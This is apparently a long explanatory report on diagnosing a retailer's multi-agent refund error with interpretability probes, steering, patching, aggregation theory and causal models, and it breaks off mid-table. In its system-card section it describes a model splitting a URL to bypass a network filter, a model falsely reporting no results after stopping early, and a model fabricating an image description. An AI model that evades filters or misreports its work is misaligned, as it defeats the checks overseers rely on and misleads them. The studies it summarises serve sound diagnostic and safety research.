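Replays, and checks on a system's own account, use only the text that goes into and comes out of each model. Interpretability researchers study the model's activations, the numbers it computes in between. In principle, these could show whether the orchestrator was already tending toward a refund before it received the rule or the information about the delay.

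### Four methods

A model processes text in layers. Each layer adds its results to a long list of numbers that the model keeps for each token. Within a layer, the attention heads move information between tokens and a feed-forward block processes each token separately.

Zheng and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activations of models diagnosing other systems' failures. A probe can also be trained on the activations of the model that acted, and might predict, for example, whether that model is about to call the payment tool. If the probe works on new cases, the activations contain information about the answer. However, the model may not use that information, and the probe may have picked up something correlated with the answer, such as the topic of the request.

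A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activations using a few "features" at a time, from a set that can exceed 100,000. Researchers label each feature by reading the text that activates it most strongly. Features can suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for, but the labels are interpretations, and the features depend on what was common in the autoencoder's training text.

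Activation patching runs the model on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other and measures how the output changes. It can show that those activations affect the output, at least for that pair of inputs.

Steering adds a fixed set of numbers, called a vector, to the activations while the model runs. If a "refund" vector makes refunds more likely and a random vector of the same length doesn't, the refund vector's direction can influence the decision, though the original decision may still have had another cause.

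### A web agent that chose elements that weren't there

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) applied all four methods to one kind of failure, in which an agent chooses an action that isn't available. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to carry out tasks on live websites. At each step it received the task, a simplified copy of the page and a list of available actions, and was told to choose only from the list. Across 300 tasks, 32.6% of its 2,071 actions weren't on the list. For example, when it had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that didn't exist, although it could have clicked "Shop".

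Ordinary code can catch all these errors by comparing the action with the list. Explaining why the model makes them is harder. Many of the invented elements had names like "Search", "Find" or "Explore", which suggests that the model had settled on a plan that the page didn't support. When Aghzal and colleagues decoded the later layers into words, the words converged on names like these in the failed cases and on labels from the page in the valid ones.

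Before the model had written anything, a probe on its activations at the end of the prompt could predict whether it would invent an action, with an AUC of 0.80. (AUC, also written AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen invented action gets a higher score than a randomly chosen valid one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The model may already have settled on a bad plan by then, or the probe may have learned to recognise pages on which the model often fails.

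The researchers steered the model along the probe's direction to test whether that direction affected the action. Steering worked best a little later, when the model was about to name its chosen element.

| Intervention | Invented actions fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steering at the end of the prompt | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| Steering as the model starts to name the element | 85.4% | 7.0% |
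| The same, at twice the strength | 0% | 96.9% |
| The same, at the original strength but with a new prompt format | 58.1% | 7.0% |
| Best change to selected heads and feed-forward blocks | 8.9% | 2.4% |

If the rates in the second row held for all the agent's actions, steering would cut the share of invented actions from 32.6% to about 9.5%. However, the 85.4% is the best result from 30 combinations of position, layer and strength, and an action counts as "fixed" if it is on the list, even if it doesn't help with the task.

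The new prompt format, which listed the actions as numbered text instead of JSON (a structured data format), lowered the fix rate by 27 percentage points. The percentages are consistent with fixes in 35 of 41 test cases before the change and 18 of 31 after it, and with so few cases the exact size of the drop is uncertain. But the probe had evidently learned something about the prompt's layout as well as about the failure. A retailer that trained a probe on its orchestrator would have to retest the probe after every edit to the instructions.

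A ready-made sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features didn't help, because the ten features that differed most between invented and valid actions mostly promoted words unrelated to the failure. Aghzal and colleagues think this happened because the autoencoder was trained on ordinary text instead of agents' runs. That is plausible, but they applied it at only one layer.

### Why the cause was hard to find

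Changing individual components fixed at most 8.9% of the invented actions. The best setting tripled the output of every attention head in one layer and halved the output of three feed-forward blocks. If those components had been responsible, this change should have fixed many more.

Researchers who trace a model's computation usually assume that a small set of components and input words is responsible for its output. In a well-known example, replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" in a question changes the model's answer from Paris to Rome, so researchers know which words to study. The web agent's prompts have no such obvious words. Patching showed that the list of actions contributed far more to the invented "Search" than the task description did, but it did not show which property of the list mattered.

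The relevant part of the prompt also varied from step to step. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element before, so the model could still recover it from its record of earlier actions when Aghzal and colleagues scrambled the list.

Patching can also overlook components that share the work. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that a component's score depends on what the rest of the model is doing. Let Y(x, m) be the output when the model reads input x but one component's activation comes from input m. With an original input a and an altered input a′, there are two ways to measure the component's effect:

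removing it from the original run = Y(a, a) − Y(a, a′)

restoring it in the altered run = Y(a′, a) − Y(a′, a′)

The effect of removing one component can depend on whether another is present, which is called an interaction. In the refund reruns, removing the memory note prevented 60 refunds with the old policy in place and 15 without it. In GPT-2, a small early language model, some attention heads take over a job only when the usual heads stop doing it, so removing one of these backup heads alone has little effect.

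The interaction tends to grow as the two inputs become less alike. On a task where the inputs differed by one word, the two measures gave almost the same ranking of GPT-2's heads (correlation 0.996). With less similar inputs and a larger version of GPT-2, the correlation fell to 0.15. Two steps of an agent's run rarely differ by only one word, so the two measures may disagree when used to compare them.

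Patching copies activations from one run into another, so it needs two runs that are alike except for one controlled difference. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create such pairs by deleting the valid action that the agent had chosen and running the step again. The agent then invented an action in only 38% of cases. By the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs 28% of the time, and the pages it had reached had only about half their words in common, so copying activations between the runs would no longer have isolated a single cause.

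The study covers one small model and one kind of failure, and its changes to components were too crude to rule out a compact mechanism that nobody has found. Still, it is a fair test of what an investigator could do with current tools. The tools predicted the decision and often changed it, but they didn't reveal how the model made it.

### Why an agent calls a tool at all

Researchers have made more progress on a narrower decision, whether to call a tool or reply in text. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, studied it mainly in Qwen3-8B, which starts every tool call with the same special token. They wrote 500 pairs of coding requests that differed in a single verb, and kept only pairs in which changing the verb changed the model's choice. For example, the model called a tool when asked to "write" a function but replied in text when asked to "discuss"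 it.

Copying the activations at one layer from the end of a "write" prompt into a "discuss" prompt produced a tool call every time. Averaging the difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt over 300 pairs gave a vector. On the other 200 pairs, adding the vector to "discuss" prompts raised the rate of tool calls from 0 to 100%, and subtracting it from "write" prompts lowered the rate from 100% to 0.

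The vector also had some effect in long simulated customer-service runs with up to 43 tools and more than 15,000 tokens of context. Subtracting it stopped 36.7% of tool calls, and adding it turned 70.0% of text replies into tool calls. With a random vector of the same length, these rates were 1.5% and 0%. Gong and colleagues found similar vectors in six other open models. Across all seven models, the average of the subtraction and addition rates ranged from 48% to 85%.

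They also partly explain how the decision forms. The text around a request, especially the template that shows how to write a tool call, makes the model more likely to call a tool. With the template, the average probability of a call was 0.85 for neutral requests and 0.004 for requests with verbs like "discuss". Without it, the probability was almost zero for both. Verbs like "discuss" activate features that make a call less likely. Switching off the five most suppressive features raised the call rate on those prompts from 0% to 25.5%, so they caused some of the suppression but far from all of it.

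This account goes further than the web-agent study because it connects a property of the request to an internal change and then to an action. But it covers only the first token of the response and doesn't cover whether the model chose the right tool. The researchers also switched off Qwen3-8B's written reasoning, and an orchestrator that reasons before it acts may reach the decision differently.

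### Which tool, and where its inputs came from

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied how eight open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters choose between tools. They averaged each model's activations over a few example requests for each of 15 tools. Adding the difference between two tools' averages to the model's activations switched the call to the target tool in 56–78% of pairs, depending on the model. Adding random vectors switched at most 3 of 210 pairs in the three models they examined most closely. This kind of steering switched 31–43% of individual calls in stored customer-service conversations.

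Wu and colleagues could also read the appropriate tool from the activations, but a separate program given only the customer's request did about as well. The activations may therefore have revealed what the request was about instead of what the model was going to do. To test this, the researchers shuffled the list of tools, which sometimes changed the model's answer without changing the request. In Gemma 3 4B, the tool read from the activations matched the model's answer under the same order 172 times and its answer under the other order 75 times. The corresponding counts were 76 and 76 in Qwen3 4B, and 92 and 80 in Llama 3.1 8B. Only the Gemma result is good evidence that the reading reflected the model's own choice.

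Similar comparisons matter for two other studies. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, ran Qwen3-32B as an agent in simulated retail customer service. For 1,129 pairs of tool calls, their probe predicted whether a value in the later call had come from the result of the earlier one. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, trained probes on sparse-autoencoder features to predict whether an agent needed a tool and how risky its next tool call would be. The table compares some of these probes with simpler methods that don't look inside the acting model.

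| Prediction | Using activations | Without activations |
|---|---|---|
| One call supplied a value to another (Sun and Kazakov) | AUC 0.869 | 0.792 from the order of the calls; 0.830 with shared wording and tool names added |
| The model will choose the wrong tool (Wu and colleagues) | AUC 0.74–0.79 | 0.72–0.75 from whether the tools on the list had example requests |
| Risk of the next call, in GPT-OSS 20B (Tatsat and Shater) | 90.3% correct | 88.8% by always answering "low" |

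In Tatsat and Shater's counts, 876 of 987 calls were low-risk, so answering "low-risk" every time would be 88.8% accurate. Their probe has some use, because it found 49 of the 69 high-risk calls, all of which a constant answer would miss. But a headline accuracy of 90% makes it look much better than it is.

Sun and Kazakov's probe has a small but probably real advantage over call order, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.13. When they patched the activations, the probe's later reading shifted slightly, but the agent's next call never changed. An investigator also has little need for the probe, because matching identical strings in the trace finds the same links.

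Tatsat and Shater, who work at Barclays, found that probes on raw activations were more accurate than probes on features when both were applied to the data set used for training. They prefer features because an auditor can read the labels, but the leading labels for "needs a tool" in GPT-OSS included "mathematical expressions, numbers" and "legal and formal language", from which an auditor would learn very little. Removing the ten most important features changed 4 of 10 predictions by the probe. They acknowledge that this tests what the probe relies on and doesn't show what makes the agent act.

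### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers can also use internal evidence to investigate a single episode. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives several examples. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a network that translates activations into short written descriptions. An AI investigator based on Claude then compared the descriptions with the text of suspicious runs, looking for mismatches.

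In one run, the model had to search a knowledge base exhaustively for a survey. It made a single tool call, reported that there were no relevant papers and stopped. The transcript shows that it stopped too early, but not why. The descriptions of its activations included "token budget exhaustion / early termination", although a counter in the context showed 2.43 million tokens remaining. An investigator could hypothesize that the model stopped because it treated its token budget as exhausted, and test this by changing or removing the counter and rerunning the step.

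In another case, the model described an image in detail although the input contained only a placeholder. The input was enough to show that the description was false. The descriptions of the model's activations repeatedly referred to fabrication, which suggests that the model hadn't simply mistaken the placeholder for a picture.

Sometimes the transcript was almost enough by itself. A model without permission to use the internet wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable, then split a web address into pieces to get it past a filter. This appeared in the activation descriptions as a "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter". An engineer would probably have concluded the same from the command, but the description adds evidence against an innocent explanation.

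Anthropic warns that the network can hallucinate, and that a description shows only that the model associated the situation with a concept, not that the model acted on that concept. In one episode, the model stopped partway through writing harmful text while the descriptions suggested that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic couldn't determine whether this suspicion contributed to the refusal. The episodes came from runs that other checks had flagged, so they don't show how often such mismatches occur.

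Anthropic used sparse autoencoders for similar work in its card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on that card, lists features with labels such as "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". *Overview*, from the same notes, reports that positive emotions inside the model made it deliberate less and act more impulsively. An investigator would still have to show that this general tendency operated in a particular run.

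### Who can look inside

All these methods need the model's activations, and most also need its weights. Most companies that deploy agents reach their models through an API, which returns text and perhaps some token probabilities. They can't run a probe, so they must rely on whatever the developer publishes or agrees to investigate. Anthropic, by contrast, ran its probes on every transcript during most of the later stages of training.

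A retailer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can use them too. It can recompute the activations, apart from small rounding differences, by running the exact recorded context through the same weights, so it doesn't need to have saved them. The hardware can be modest for a small model. Aghzal and colleagues, for example, ran all their experiments on a single graphics processor. Finding labelled examples and people who can interpret the results may be harder.

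If the retailer's orchestrator is a closed model, running its context through an open model won't solve the problem, because the activations would come from a model that didn't make the decision.

### What a probe could show about the refund

If the orchestrator is an open-weight model, the retailer could train a probe on earlier conversations to predict whether the orchestrator would pay a refund, then apply it at several points in this run. If the probe already predicted a refund at step 1, before the orchestrator had asked for the rules, and stopped predicting one when the investigator removed the memory note, this would suggest that the note had an early influence. The invented replays showed that the note mattered, but not at which step it had its effect.

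The retailer would also need a control, because a classifier that read only the text of the context might predict refunds just as well as the probe. If it did, the probe would add nothing. Steering against the probe's direction, with a random vector for comparison, would test whether that direction could affect the payment.

Patching is easier here than it was for the web agent. The investigator can keep the recorded context at step 6 and replace only the note with a neutral sentence of the same length. Copying activations between these two matched versions could show which layers and tokens carry the note's influence on the decision.

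The tool-call vector would be less informative. At step 6 the orchestrator could either call the payment tool or answer the customer, so subtracting the vector might well prevent the refund. But it would do so by making the model less likely to call any tool, regardless of why it had chosen to issue the refund.

A probe on the orchestrator could not show what happened to the 14-day policy or that the 7-day rule was out of date, because neither document reached the orchestrator's context. A probe of its activations at step 6 might well show that the orchestrator believed, if "believed" is the right word, that policy allowed the refund. That reading would be accurate even though the belief was false.

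The subagent did receive both documents. If the retailer had that model's weights too, a probe at step 4 might show whether the model's activations represented the conflict before it wrote its answer. This would help distinguish a conflict that the subagent failed to detect from one that it detected but left out. Combining this finding with one about the orchestrator would be a separate problem. If neither document stated which policy was in force, the subagent's activations couldn't contain that information either, so the retailer would have to check its own records.

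## Whether explanations of the parts add up to an explanation of the whole

Even if probes showed what happened inside the subagent and the orchestrator, the retailer would still have to connect the two findings through the sentence one model sent the other. Researchers disagree about whether such findings for every component would explain the refund, or whether the system as a whole needs a separate explanation.

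### Three views of what to explain

Zhu and colleagues argue that an explanation has to cover the system as a whole. They imagine an investigator who has a map of the pixels that influenced an image model, a list of the words a language model attended to, and a log of tool calls. The investigator can't compare these records to find the faulty component because they have no common unit. Errors also take time to show. A misreading at step t might narrow the reasoning at t + 2, affect the tool choice at t + 4 and cause a visible failure only at t + 7, and each step could look reasonable given what came before it. If the system handles many requests at once, the investigator must also work out which records belong to the failed one.

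Several of the same researchers took the argument further in *Position*, a position paper for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues give the example of a medical system whose referrals to palliative care drift over time. The cause lies in how the system weights its memories and in a handoff between components, so no single output contains the fault. They propose a framework called ATLIS, in which examining the insides of individual models is one layer among several. Other layers monitor behaviour, connect the findings about models' insides to higher-level reasoning, analyse coordination between agents, and check safety. According to the Vector Institute, the monitoring is light enough to run continuously, while the full analysis of a model's internals is for incidents.

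Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht (2025), in *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, start from similar failures but focus much more on what happens inside the models. They distinguish toxic agreement, in which agents copy and amplify each other's harmful content, from groupthink, in which pressure to conform suppresses dissent. Studying only behaviour may turn up a prompt that prevents the failure in tests, but researchers who don't know the mechanism can't tell whether the prompt will still work in a new context. In one hypothetical example, two agents discuss whether to exclude a group of people from a forum. An attention head in one model copies the other agent's last harmful word, and steering the model away from this copying changes the joint decision. Lee and colleagues want researchers to record such findings on "mechanism cards", with the evidence for each component's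 role, a diagram of what passes between the agents, and predictions that others can test.

This is a research agenda without experiments. The web-agent study also gives a reason for caution, since steering often changed the model's action without revealing how the model had chosen it. But the basic point is sound, because a message can influence a group only through the models that read it. A full account of the message's influence therefore has to include what happens inside those models.

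A group may also be easier to understand than any of its members. In *Conversable Complexity*, Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) compare agents to cells, which are complicated inside but can be treated as units by biologists studying an organism. Agents interact in ordinary language, so an investigator can read their messages, edit one and see what changes, or ask an agent why it acted. Agents also leave traces in shared files and tools. In an earlier simulation, researchers used the agents' memory records to work out how news had spread through a group, without examining any activations.

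The refund case partly supports this view. The 7-day sentence is easy to check against the policy, but no message in the run mentions the memory note's influence. Najarro and colleagues accept that what agents write can be deceptive or incomplete, and recommend checking it against other kinds of evidence.

### Three reviewers and a voting rule

A small example makes the dispute easier to judge, because an investigator can know everything about each part of it. Suppose the retailer adds three reviewer models to its system. A refund now has two conditions: the delay must be long enough, and the customer must have asked for a refund. In a new case, the promised delivery date is ambiguous, and the customer has written "sort this out or I want my money back". The reviewers disagree:

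| | Delay long enough? | Refund requested? | Pay the refund? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The scaffold has to combine these answers. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) describes two standard ways to do it. Under the premise-based procedure, the group votes on each condition and then draws the conclusion that follows. Both conditions pass by two votes to one, so the customer gets the refund. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the group votes only on the conclusion, and the refund fails by two votes to one.

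Kornhauser and Sager described this problem in 1986 for courts with several judges, and it became known as the doctrinal paradox or the discursive dilemma. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) gives a version in which three judges must decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it. *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (2010) gives the example of a committee that will adopt a network protocol only if it is both secure and scalable.

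A perfect explanation of each reviewer, down to every attention head, would account for all six answers in the first two columns but would not show whether the customer gets any money. Adding the voting rule, which might be five lines of code, would settle that.

The rule also determines which answers mattered. When the panel votes on each condition, changing any one of four answers would stop the refund: either of A's, B's "yes" on the delay, or C's "yes" on the request. The refund therefore depended on answers from B and C, who both opposed it. When the panel votes on the conclusion, changing any one of those four answers makes no difference, but changing either B's "no" or C's "no" would reverse the refusal. An investigator who studied the reviewers closely but didn't know the rule could concentrate on the wrong answers.

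Developers have many other rules to choose from. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes consensus rules that require half, two-thirds or all of the agents to agree, four kinds of voting, and a judge that reads the final answers and writes a new one.

The example is a good argument against explaining only the models, but it doesn't show that the system has a property its components can't account for. The voting rule is part of the scaffold's code, which is itself a component. Zhu and colleagues write that a system's behaviour "cannot be reduced to the sum of component-level explanations". That is true if the sum is only a set of separate explanations, but not if it includes how the components connect. In principle, the components and their connections should be enough to explain any recorded run, because each step follows from the earlier ones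 given the models, the code, the inputs and the random choices. In practice, investigators have difficulty using that information.

### Effects that no component has alone

Scoring components one at a time can miss their combined effect. Suppose the scaffold sends a case to a staff member whenever two reviewers disagree, and each reviewer independently says "yes" half the time. Knowing one reviewer's answer doesn't help predict whether the case will go to a staff member, but both answers together determine it.

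Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a way to measure such effects. Mutual information, I, is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, measured in bits. For two sources X₁ and X₂ and an outcome Y, it splits into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

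Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. In the example, the two answers together carry one bit about the outcome, and all of it is synergistic. If the reviewers were copies that always agreed, and the scaffold did what they said, all the information would be redundant.

Riedl and Rosas would call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. This makes "more than the sum of its parts" a testable but modest claim. The two-reviewer check qualifies as emergent, although one line of code explains it completely. Synergy therefore means that separate scores for the components will leave something out, but the components and their connections can still explain the behaviour.

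It is harder to measure than to define. The standard quantities give three equations for the four unknowns, so researchers have to choose a definition of redundancy. Some of the properties they want from that definition are incompatible. The number of terms also grows so fast that a full decomposition becomes intractable at six sources, and most studies look at pairs or triplets instead.

One such study, which Riedl and Rosas summarise, used groups of ten language-model agents. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low, and didn't know the group's size or the other guesses. Some groups had no further instructions, some had agents with different personas, and some had agents who were told to think about what the others might do. The group's error predicted its own future better than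 the agents' separate guesses did, even when what each guess predicted was added together. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but their interaction did (p = 0.014), which suggests that the agents needed both a shared aim and different roles. The analysis shows that a joint pattern existed and helped, but doesn't identify what in the models produced it.

The refund reruns also contained a joint effect between the memory note and the old policy, which the Shapley calculation divided between them. Zhu and colleagues object to using SHAP, which relies on the same calculation, for whole components. SHAP needs a result for every combination of components, and most combinations are meaningless because a system without its perception module or its payment tool can't do the task. The objection is right about removing essential components, but the reruns avoided the problem because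 the system still worked in all four conditions.

### When the group changes what its members do

An explanation of a model is reliable only for inputs like those the investigator tested, and a model in a group can receive very different inputs. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested how peer messages affected six open-weight models that judged whether content was unsafe. Each model judged an item alone and then again after a message from six simulated peers, who either abstained or all gave the wrong answer. The panel flagged an item if at least four of the six models did. One harmless item was the question "What's the best way to gut a fish?" All six models called it safe when judging alone, and all six called it unsafe after the simulated peers did.

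The table gives the share of harmless items flagged as unsafe across six datasets. The last column is a prediction based on each model's error rate in that condition, assuming the models' errors are independent.

| Condition | Average model | Panel | Predicted panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 36.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| Peers abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
| Peers say "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

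If all six models had the same error rate p, the prediction would be

P(at least 4 of 6 wrong) = 15p⁴(1 − p)² + 6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶

At p = 0.875 this is 97%, and using each model's own rate, it is 100%. Voting reduces errors when most voters are usually right and increases them when most are usually wrong.

These results support explaining components more than they first appear to. The members' error rates predicted the panel's failure almost exactly, provided that Hu and Qu measured those rates with the peers' message in the context. A retailer that tested its reviewers one at a time, without that message, would expect the panel to reduce false alarms. The prediction was also too low for models judging alone, because they tended to misjudge the same difficult items.

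The experiment is limited because the peers were fixed text and the six models are small and no longer recent. The message changed 8–20% of the correct judgements that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini made on harmless items, depending on the dataset, and 12–58% of those made by the newer GPT-5.4 mini. The six open models adopted the judgement they were pushed towards 75.3% of the time when it was "unsafe" but only 16.8% of the time when it was "safe", so the panel missed few additional harmful items.

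Much of this apparent social pressure may not be social. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), Hu and Qu gave six small open models questions they had answered correctly, followed by six lines that asserted a wrong answer. When the lines had no speaker, the models changed 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% when they were simply asked to check their answers. Attributing the lines to a panel of experts raised the figure from 66.5% to 79.4%, while labelling them "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on lowered it to 57.4%.

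This supports Lee and colleagues' interest in the insides of models, since what looks like conformity in a group is mostly an individual model's response to repeated text. Questioning a group's members seems a less promising way to understand the group, because the models' explanations rarely mentioned the text that had changed their answers.

A group's starting point can matter as much as its members. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of 50 agents that all ran the same model and chose between two opinions. At each step, one agent saw the current opinions of the others and stated its own, with no memory of earlier steps. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, an agent's chance of choosing the first opinion nearly always followed the same S-shaped curve:

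P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here m is the share of agents that hold the first opinion minus the share that hold the second, β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own bias towards the first opinion. Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. In an evenly split group, an agent chooses the first opinion 69% of the time, and about 99% of the group ends up holding it. But if 95% of the agents start with the second opinion, the next agent chooses the first only 6% of the time, and about 94% of the group keeps the second. The models, code and instructions are identical in the two cases, so an explanation of the outcome has to include how opinions were split at the start.

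De Marzo and colleagues observed this with real models. On one question, groups running Gemma 3 27B always reached the same opinion when they started evenly split, but nearly always reached the opposite one when they started split 90–10. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, they chose renewables whatever the starting split. The fitted values of β and h imply that groups can get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B and 30% with ChatGPT. De Marzo and colleagues call a stuck group "misaligned", meaning only that it holds the opinion it would not have reached from an even split, which may be harmless.

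Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, varied the connections instead, following one false claim through groups with different layouts. In their model, each colleague who has adopted the claim gives an agent a separate chance β of adopting it in the next round. If k colleagues have adopted it, the agent's total chance is 1 − (1 − β)ᵏ. (This β is unrelated to the conformity β above.)

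| Layout | Fitted β | Share of agents with the claim at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Central hub | 0.67 | 100% |
| Layers | 0.92 | 92% |
| Layers with sideways links | 0.85 | 82% |
| Decentralised | 0.37 | 98% |

The decentralised group had the lowest β, but its agents heard from more colleagues. With three colleagues, a β of 0.37 gives a 75% chance of adoption per round. In every layout, agents that had adopted the claim almost never dropped it. The variation in β is a problem for explanations built from components, because it suggests that an agent's susceptibility measured in one layout may not hold in another.

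Following the group can sometimes help. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) reports that when groups of language models discussed a question, a single case of an agent following a better-informed majority could turn the group's loss into a gain, and a single case of following a worse-informed one could turn a gain into a loss.

Some figures for how much groups of agents amplify errors need more care. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines one measure as the error rate of a multi-agent system divided by that of a single agent, and another as the extra computation caused by coordination failures. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) quotes that study's amplification factors as 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centrally coordinated ones. The 17.2 can be a ratio of error rates only if the single agent was wrong less than 6% of the time, because an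 error rate can't exceed 100%. Anyone quoting the figure would need to check which measure it is.

### Testing a short account of a large system

An investigator with all the models, code and records could reproduce the refund and still be unable to explain it briefly. A useful explanation leaves out most of that material, so the investigator needs to check that nothing important is missing. Causal abstraction provides a precise test. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) extends earlier definitions of causal abstraction, by Rubenstein and colleagues and by Beckers and Halpern, to systems of several agents.

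The test compares a detailed system, with variables V, to a simple account with fewer variables, V*. One function, τ, translates states of the detailed system into the terms of the simple account. Another, ω, does the same for interventions. In simplified notation, the account passes if, for every intervention y that it is supposed to cover,

P(τ(V) | do(y)) = P(V* | do(ω(y)))

To check a simple account against the detailed system, the investigator changes the system, runs it and summarises the result, then makes the corresponding change in the account and reads off its prediction. Both must give the same outcomes with the same probabilities, including when nothing is changed.

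One short account of the panel is that "the system pays if most reviewers think the delay is long enough and most think the customer asked for a refund". This account passes when the panel votes on each condition, because changes to the reviewers' answers can affect the outcome only by changing one of the two majorities. It fails when the panel votes on the conclusion. If A and B answered yes to both questions and C answered no to both, the two majorities would be the same as before, but the panel would now pay.

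Jørgensen and colleagues found a similar dependence on the voting rule in a larger simulation. In it, 1,000 citizens across five countries voted on how much to pollute, and the researchers changed citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might. The simple account treated each country as a single agent with its own preferences. The researchers measured how well this account predicted pollution after the change, compared with a baseline that assumed the change had no effect.

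| Voting rule | Error of the simple account | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, which charges voters for their effect on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median of the citizens' votes | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen, chosen at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating a country as one agent worked well under the first two rules and was worse than useless under the third. Part of that failure was unavoidable, because no fixed prediction can match a random choice of citizen. The successes depended on a neural network that learned to translate changes in 1,000 citizens' preferences into changes in five countries' preferences. A simple account helps a human reader much less if only a neural network can translate the detailed changes into its terms.

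The same paper gives a case where descriptions of the parts leave out something that the system-level account includes. In actor-critic, a common design for learning systems, one part learns to predict rewards and another learns to choose actions that the first part rates highly. In a standard analysis, neither part has an incentive to manipulate its surroundings. Jørgensen and colleagues proved, for a one-step version, that a single agent maximising the reward is a valid abstraction of the pair, and such an agent can have that incentive. The result follows from the parts and their connections, but someone who examined each part separately could easily miss it.

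The retailer can apply the test to its own explanations. "The system paid because it thought refunds were allowed after 7 days" predicts that deleting the memory note will make no difference, but in the invented reruns the deletion reduced refunds from 90 in 100 to 30. An account with two causes, the note and the rule, can match the results in all four conditions of that experiment, but only because the retailer built it from those results, so testing it requires new interventions. The retailer could leave the old policy in the library and change the subagent's answer to "refunds are allowed after 14 days". Under the two-cause account, this is equivalent to replacing the old policy, so with the note present it should again leave 20 refunds in 100. If it left only 5, the account would be missing something between the library and the orchestrator. Perhaps the subagent sometimes gives the wrong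 rule even when it has read only the right policy.

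## Dividing responsibility among components, people and firms

Suppose the two-cause account passes its test, and the retailer accepts that the memory note and the old policy together led to the refund. The retailer still has to decide who should bear the $240 loss and who has to change something, because a list of causes doesn't settle either question. The customer's question was also a cause, since there would have been no run without it, but nobody would hold the customer responsible for asking about a parcel.

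### What counts as a cause

Lawyers often use the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The test gives the wrong answer when a second cause would have produced B anyway. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the test even though it caused the damage.

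Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, dealt with such cases by writing the situation as a causal model, in which rules state how each variable depends on the others. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified their definition. A fact, or a set of facts, is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The facts and the outcome both happened.
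2. Changing those facts, while holding some other variables (or none) at the values they actually had, would have prevented the outcome.
3. No smaller set of those facts meets the first two conditions.

Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw is a cause. Removing Billy's throw makes no difference, whichever facts we hold fixed.

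The refund could have had the same structure. Suppose the scaffold had kept a copy of the 7-day rule in case the subagent failed to answer. The refund would then have gone ahead even without the subagent's sentence. The sentence would still be an actual cause of the refund, because the scaffold never used the copy.

The answer always depends on which variables are in the model. If the retailer's model has no variable for a check on payments, the lack of a check can't be a cause. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) considers this an advantage, because people then have to argue about which model represents the situation better. But whoever chooses the variables can leave out their own contribution.

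### Degrees of responsibility

Actual causation is all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a degree:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this cause alone. The degree is 0 for anything that isn't a cause.

Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result. But if five voters had switched sides, the vote would have been 6–5, and any remaining supporter could have reversed it. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, any of the six supporters could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1.

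A simplified refund case has no randomness and two possible causes, the memory note and the 7-day rule. In one version the orchestrator pays only if both are present, and in the other it pays if either is.

| | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|
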